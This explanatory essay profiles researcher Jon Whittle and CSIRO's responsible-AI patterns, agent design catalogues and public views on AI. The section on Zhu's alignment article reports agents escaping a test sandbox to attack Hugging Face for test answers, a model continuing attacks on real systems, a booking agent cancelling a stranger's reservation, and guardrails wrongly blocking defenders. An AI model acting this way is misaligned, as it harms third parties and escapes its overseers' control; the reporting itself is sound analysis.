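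The bank contains 245 questions across 26 categories and three levels. Lee and colleagues based the questions on AI ethics principles and linked them to regulations such as the European Union's AI Act. They tried the questions on eight research projects and in a framework for investors that involved 28 companies. They also showed how the questions apply to AI agents.

They acknowledge that 245 questions may be too many and that people may treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Later work on the bank partly addresses both concerns. CSIRO's *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment* has an interactive version that filters the questions by stage of development, type of risk or method of evaluation. In the abstract of what appears to be the final version, Lee and colleagues label the questions by role, so that executives and developers can find the ones meant for them. They also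 call the set "evidence-oriented". Asking for evidence makes it harder to tick a box without doing the work, although somebody still has to check whether the evidence is good.

### Do the patterns reduce harm?

Lu and colleagues don't measure the catalogue's usefulness or effectiveness. In the September 2023 version of their paper, they say they plan to test both in industrial projects.

They do provide some indirect evidence, since several patterns come from older fields of engineering that have long relied on them. Failure mode and effects analysis, in which experts list the ways each part could fail and rank the risks, dates from an American military document of 1949. Boeing has used fault trees, diagrams that trace how small failures combine into large ones, since 1966. Such methods give a team a sensible place to start, but people are more likely to disagree about whether a shortlist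 is unfair than about whether a plane has crashed. Lu and colleagues also warn that failure mode and effects analysis can miss complex failures that involve the whole system, and that fault trees become unwieldy in large systems.

The known uses are weaker evidence because they show that an organisation has adopted something like the pattern, but not that it worked. For the "diverse team" pattern, for example, Lu and colleagues cite Google's diversity report and similar efforts at Microsoft and Meta, but don't compare the products of more and less diverse teams.

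Lee and colleagues report that two case studies show how the Question Bank reveals risks, helps teams decide where to put their effort, and supports alignment with policy. Teams still have to find effective fixes for those risks.

A direct test would be slow but fairly simple. Researchers could ask some of a company's teams to use the patterns while comparable teams carried on as before, then count errors, complaints and unfair outcomes over a year or two. Even a good result might not show which patterns had helped.

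### Patterns for AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal, plans how to reach it and carries out the steps, often by using other software. Most current agents run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reviews 57 studies, adds examples from real products, and describes 18 patterns for designing agents. Whittle is the last of its eight authors, and a journal published it in 2025.

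Some of these patterns help an agent work out what the user wants. A "passive goal creator" works from what the user types, while a "proactive" one also gathers information from the user's surroundings, for example through a camera or by reading the screen. Other patterns cover planning, choosing tools and dividing work between agents. Three are for checking a plan: the agent reviews its own plan, another agent or model reviews it, or a person does.

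"Multimodal guardrails" are the pattern most directly concerned with safety. They sit between the foundation model and everything else, and inspect the model's inputs and outputs. For example, they can remove personal details from a request or stop an offensive answer. Among the drawbacks, Liu and colleagues note that guardrails need extra computing resources and that complex ones can make a final decision hard to explain.

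A decision model helps designers choose between patterns. If the budget is tight, for instance, an agent can query the foundation model once for a whole plan. With a larger budget, it can query the model at each step, which makes the reasoning more reliable and the plan easier to explain.

Liu and colleagues report using the patterns in their own research projects. One project, Universal Task Assistant, reads a phone's screen to help people use unfamiliar apps. Another, Prompt Sapper, helps people build AI services by linking several steps. These projects show that developers can use the patterns in working software, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claimed benefits and drawbacks "still require quantification".

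*Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) describes catalogues like CSIRO's as valuable inventories but argues that most work of this kind lacks a cohesive theory, such as systems theory, to guide the design of an agent. A catalogue drawn from existing work can miss a problem that nobody has met yet. But a designer with a product to finish may get more help from 18 worked-out solutions than from a theory that still has to be applied.

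### Zhu's article on alignment

In August 2026, nine months after Whittle left, Liming Zhu wrote a CSIRO article about how agents can go wrong, *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality*. Zhu, a CSIRO research director, co-wrote both catalogues, the book and the Question Bank with Whittle. Whittle did not co-write the article, so it is better evidence of the CSIRO group's later thinking than of his own.

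Zhu describes an OpenAI security test in which agents broke out of the testing environment, reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, because its systems might contain the answers. In a more ordinary case, an Australian asked an agent to book gym classes. The booking software didn't enforce the limits it displayed, so the agent booked further ahead than it should have. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled somebody else's reservation.

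Zhu argues that more rules may help, but that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, and that a rule is useful only if the agent can tell when it applies. In an Anthropic test, agents were told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model found evidence that it might be on the open internet and kept attacking.

Guardrails can also fail by blocking legitimate requests. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack on it, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

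These cases expose weaknesses in the earlier patterns. The responsible AI catalogue includes an "ethical sandbox", which isolates an AI component while developers learn how it behaves, but this works only if the component stays inside. Guardrails check requests and answers, but the same request can be harmful from one person and legitimate from another.

Lu and colleagues did write their patterns with unpredictable software in mind. They stress that AI systems are uncertain and autonomous, many of their examples involve self-driving vehicles, and one pattern calls for continuous risk assessment because a single check isn't enough. But an agent with internet access can do far more things than a self-driving car, and its developers can't list them all beforehand.

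Zhu therefore puts more weight on context and authority. He asks how much judgement developers should build into a model, how much should come from a separate system that supervises it, and whether the model's maker should control that supervision. The article's summary line is that alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy". The group's 2022 catalogue already includes a component that continuously checks an AI's results, but the question of who should control such supervision is much more prominent in Zhu's article.

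Liu and colleagues had largely set that question aside. They distinguish agents that act on somebody's behalf from those that actively pursue goals, and concentrate on the second sense because the first would need a thorough analysis of governance. The gym agent was acting on somebody's behalf as well as actively pursuing a goal.

The retailer would face the same difficulty if it replaced its CV-screening software with an agent and told it to find good store managers. The test on 400 CVs wouldn't cover what happened if the agent started searching applicants' social media or sending them messages. The black box would still be useful, as would strict limits on which systems the agent could reach and a rule that a recruiter must approve every rejection. The retailer could use these controls without predicting how the agent would do the task, but it would have to decide what the agent may do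 on its behalf.

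## What does Whittle say in public about AI's benefits and dangers?

Whittle often explains AI to people who don't build it. He has written for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for general readers, hosted CSIRO's *Everyday AI* podcast, and published a guide for managers. On Melbourne Business School's podcast in 2026, he described himself as an "AI positivist", meaning he believes AI is ultimately a force for good but has some "pretty serious risks". He doubts that AI does much for a badly run business, and he worries less than many AI researchers that it could end humanity.

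### Does AI make people more productive?

In a June article in *The Conversation*, Hajkowicz and Whittle (2023) argued that AI can't rescue a badly run business. They wrote that AI won't turn "a dumb organisation" into a smart one and will only help it do foolish things faster. A friend of theirs, a senior manager at a global engineering company, used ChatGPT to write reports that he knew nobody would read. ChatGPT saved him time, but the company would have saved more by dropping the reports.

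They acknowledged that AI can help, citing the Australian bank Westpac, which said its software engineers had become 46% more productive with no loss of quality. They also thought AI would very likely raise productivity across society in the long run.

Two years later, in *Does AI actually boost productivity? The evidence is murky*, Whittle (2025) reviewed the research. He defined productivity as how much people produce from a given amount of labour and other inputs. He then separated three levels, because a gain at one level may not carry over to the next:

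| Level | What it means | Evidence of gains | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | How efficiently one person gets tasks done | With AI, 5,200 customer support agents resolved 14% more issues an hour; the less experienced gained 35% | In a survey of 2,500 professionals, 77% of workers said generative AI had added to their workload |
| Organisational | How well an organisation achieves its goals | The OECD estimates gains of 0% to 11% from older, task-specific AI | An analysis of 300,000 US firms found no significant link with AI adoption |
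| National | Economic output per hour worked | None so far | Gains may take years to appear, or never come |

The best study of individuals that Whittle cites is an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it, and AI probably made the difference because researchers randomly assigned who would use it. The 77% figure measures only how workers felt about their workload. Both findings could easily be true, since managers may expect more from people who work faster.

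There is less evidence on organisations. The analysis of US firms dates from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Both that analysis and the OECD's estimate are of limited use for understanding generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Whittle ended by arguing that "faster isn't always better". His example was that someone who answers emails more quickly gets more emails back. He would like AI to slow people down and give them room for new ideas. The email example helps explain how a personal gain can disappear inside an organisation, but he cites no evidence that using AI this way would lead to better ideas.

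By 2026 he was calling productivity "a bit of a red herring". He told Melbourne Business School that AI can make individuals 5% to 70% more productive, depending on the task, but that organisations weren't yet seeing similar gains. He wants companies to use AI for things they couldn't do before. One of his examples is a CSIRO underwater glider that spots crown-of-thorns starfish, a pest on the Great Barrier Reef, about ten times as efficiently as a human diver. By his own 2025 definition, that is also a productivity gain, so his objection is to companies that use AI only to speed up their existing work.

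He has become a little more cautious about jobs. Around 2023, The Brilliant reported his view that Australians had no reason to fear losing their jobs to AI in the near future. In 2026 he cited a new Australian government report that found no mass layoffs so far, but he also mentioned American evidence that AI was affecting junior staff. He thinks people overlook the threat to manual work, although robots will have to improve first. Roboticists on his CSIRO team told him that their machines could climb over rubble underground but fell over on wet grass.

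### Leadership and culture

Whittle's current advice to businesses grew out of his "dumb organisation" argument. In *AI for Business* (2026), he offers non-technical managers a framework for choosing and governing uses of AI. On a podcast run by the software company Workday, he said that many companies collect ideas for using AI before deciding what they want from it. Bebbington reports in *Disruptor, Adapter or Watcher* that Whittle assesses companies on 14 success factors, most of which concern leadership, culture and managing change.

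Saxton advertises a talk in which Whittle says that 77% of the factors behind successful adoption aren't technical, and that companies should spend $10 on people for every $1 they spend on technology. On Melbourne Business School's podcast, he credited the spending ratio to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who was describing digital projects in general. Whittle thinks it holds for AI as well.

The 77% is a share of the factors on a list, not of the results, so it is easy to misread. Even if 11 of 14 factors were about people, one of the other three could still make a project fail. Hajkowicz and Whittle themselves gave the example of 62 published studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans. In 2021, these turned out to be unusable in clinics, mostly because of data problems.

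Whittle has a commercial interest in this advice because he runs an AI company, Goldilocks AI, and teaches executives how to lead AI projects. But he was already making much the same argument in 2023, when he worked for CSIRO.

### Could AI end humanity?

In The Brilliant's profile, Whittle said there was "absolutely no evidence that AI will present an existential threat" in the near future. An existential threat is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He added that he wouldn't connect today's AI to the nuclear codes.

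He took other dangers seriously. In a speech in early 2023, which InnovationAus reported in *Data61 puts AI ethics into practice*, he warned that AI can reproduce the discrimination in its training data and that ChatGPT can write malicious code. In May, Whittle and Salvado (2023) discussed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to warn about the technology's dangers. They compared AI to an aeroplane, which flies differently from a bird and faces different risks. For example, thousands of copies of an AI system can instantly share what one has learned.

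Whittle and Salvado argued that AI is a new kind of intelligence that needs new ways of managing risk. Yet they ended by reassuring readers that people have learned to manage harmful technologies before and that AI is no different. These claims are somewhat at odds, because if AI differs from people in ways that matter for safety, experience with older technologies may not be enough.

Many experts are more worried than Whittle. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, but three of the five experts the website asked said there was no such risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. In Australia, Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate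 demise of humans* (2026) reports that the assistant productivity minister, Andrew Leigh, named rogue AI and engineered pandemics as the most likely causes of human extinction this century.

These figures show that experts disagree, but not who is right, because the figures are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions.

More direct evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents in the OpenAI test that Zhu described escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Whittle's remark about nuclear codes depends on people deciding what an AI system connects to, but nobody had connected those agents to Hugging Face. AI can also affect nuclear decisions without having the codes, and the Lowy Institute warns about the risks of building it into the systems that detect and assess threats.

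The OpenAI incident shows that capable agents can cause harm nobody asked for, which is one step in the argument that people could lose control of AI. It doesn't show that AI could wipe out humanity, since the agents were looking for the answers to a test and Hugging Face was able to investigate afterwards. Still, Whittle's "absolutely no evidence" was a strong claim in 2023 and would be harder to defend now.

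When the host of the 2026 podcast mentioned fears about superintelligence and AI running amok, Whittle replied that people tend to expect AI either to solve all the world's problems or to end humanity, and that the truth is typically somewhere in the middle. He didn't give a probability, and the middle could include risks that most people would find terrifying, such as a 10% chance of extinction.

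### Is AI just statistics?

Whittle hates the name "artificial intelligence" because it encourages people to think of software as human. On the 2026 podcast he called the technology "just large-scale statistical pattern matching". Books+Publishing's *AI for Business* quotes a similar line from his book: "AI is not magic. It's just maths."

This is a fair description of how a language model learns. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model gets better at predicting text. But the description doesn't set a limit on what the model can do. A correct mathematical proof is just as valid when a model writes it as when a person does, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also "just statistics" in this sense.

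Whittle told Bebbington that generative AI systems are "absolutely phenomenal". Almost 30 years ago at NASA, he tried to get AI to write code for spacecraft and gave up because it was too hard. He says that at the time he wouldn't have expected to see today's coding systems in his lifetime.

His view of AI's creativity has shifted too. In about 2023, he asked ChatGPT to draft a chapter of a children's book and found no emotion or imagination in the result. By 2026 he thought there was a case that AI has its own version of creativity, though not the human kind.

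Whittle's claim that there is evidence the most capable models are "kind of plateauing" is less well supported. He agrees with the AI critic Gary Marcus that more data and computing power won't be enough for the next big advance. Both expect that advance to come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines learning from data with explicit rules. Whittle's example is the coding tool Claude Code, which surrounds its language model with a "harness" of rules.

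That example is debatable. A harness mostly lets the model read files, run programs and see the errors, but the model still determines what to write. Whittle also said on the same podcast that AI tools had made a "step change" within six months, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau unless the harness accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

### Regulation and oversight

In 2023, Whittle and Salvado wrote that an early attempt to regulate AI in New York, in 2017, failed because auditors couldn't agree on which systems counted as AI. They proposed that regulators worry less about defining AI and more about its consequences. A law on hiring, for instance, could cover any software that rejects applicants, whether or not its maker calls it AI. This would avoid arguments over definitions, but regulators would still have to predict which consequences matter.

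On the 2026 podcast, Whittle also said that nobody can check every decision a company's AI makes, and that trying to would only slow the company down. He cited Stanford research suggesting that companies let AI make about 80% of decisions and send the riskier 20% to a person.

This works only if someone can tell in advance which decisions are risky. The gym-booking agent in Zhu's article seemed to have a low-risk job, but it cancelled a stranger's reservation.

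### Who builds AI?

In early 2023, CSIRO launched the podcast *Everyday AI*, initially a six-part series about how AI is changing fields such as conservation and sport. In an interview with CSIRO (2023) about the podcast, Whittle said that a society that cares about diversity should make it "a primary design consideration" in its software. He also said that a system that works in Australia may not suit Bangladesh, where he had helped study the values of female farmers.

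Whittle told The Brilliant that around 80% of AI practitioners worldwide are men, and that people tend to design technology for themselves, often without realising it. He gave the example of a CV-screening system that marked down applicants who had taken time off to care for children. He said women made up 55% of Data61's latest recruits.

A team with more parents on it might well have noticed that fault earlier, but only if they felt able to speak up. Whittle told CSIRO that hiring a diverse workforce isn't enough if its members expect others to shut them down. The recruitment figure shows that Data61 was hiring more women, but not whether its software improved as a result.

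### Should Australia build its own AI?

In a 2021 opinion piece for InnovationAus, *On AI 'we can't compete on scale, only expertise'*, Whittle suggested that Australia specialise in AI for farming, mining and the environment, as well as quantum AI and ethical AI. He considered fragmentation a bigger problem than the loss of talent overseas, because researchers worked separately and businesses didn't know whom to approach. Australia ranked fifth in the world for academic AI research but eleventh for AI innovation, and he wanted it to create "a genuine sovereign capability".

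At an event in April 2026, Whittle discussed the whole chain of AI technology with Simon Kriss, the head of Sovereign AI Australia. According to the organiser's summary, Whittle and Kriss (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, divided AI into six layers: data, foundation models, inference (running a model to get answers), agents, responsible AI and applications. They argued that storing data in Australia gives a false sense of security if a foreign company controls the model. Foreign governments may have legal access to the data, for example, and users may not know what the model learned from.

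Australia then lost access to some of the leading models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both models for everyone to comply, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026). In a later podcast, Whittle discussed the case for building Australian foundation models and why losing access to models like Fable had made the question more urgent, according to Technology & Security's *Every Leader is an AI Leader*.

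They also discussed the possible "Uberization" of the Australian economy. The government minister Andrew Charlton has used the same idea to describe how Australians adopt foreign technology quickly while the profits go overseas. He says Uber controls about 80% of the country's rideshare market.

Others share Whittle's wish for more Australian AI. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that in October 2026, local technology companies and AI experts urged a Senate committee to support it, even if the government had to bypass free trade agreements. But the United States Studies Centre argues that trying to build frontier AI would be inefficient for Australia, even though Washington can restrict access to American models.

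Australia would also be starting from a weak position. Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* puts it 24th of 36 countries on Stanford's index of AI activity. The National AI Centre had hoped Australia would reach eighth by 2024.

Whittle and Kriss accept that Australia was late to large language models but argue that it can still compete in whatever comes next, such as neurosymbolic AI. Their argument depends partly on Whittle's doubtful claim that current models are reaching a plateau. If larger language models keep improving, the countries that already have the most computing power will probably keep their lead.

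A more modest case doesn't depend on a plateau. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* points to France, which has built models that are less advanced than the best but good enough to run a government and an economy. A country with such a model could keep essential services going if the US cut off access again.
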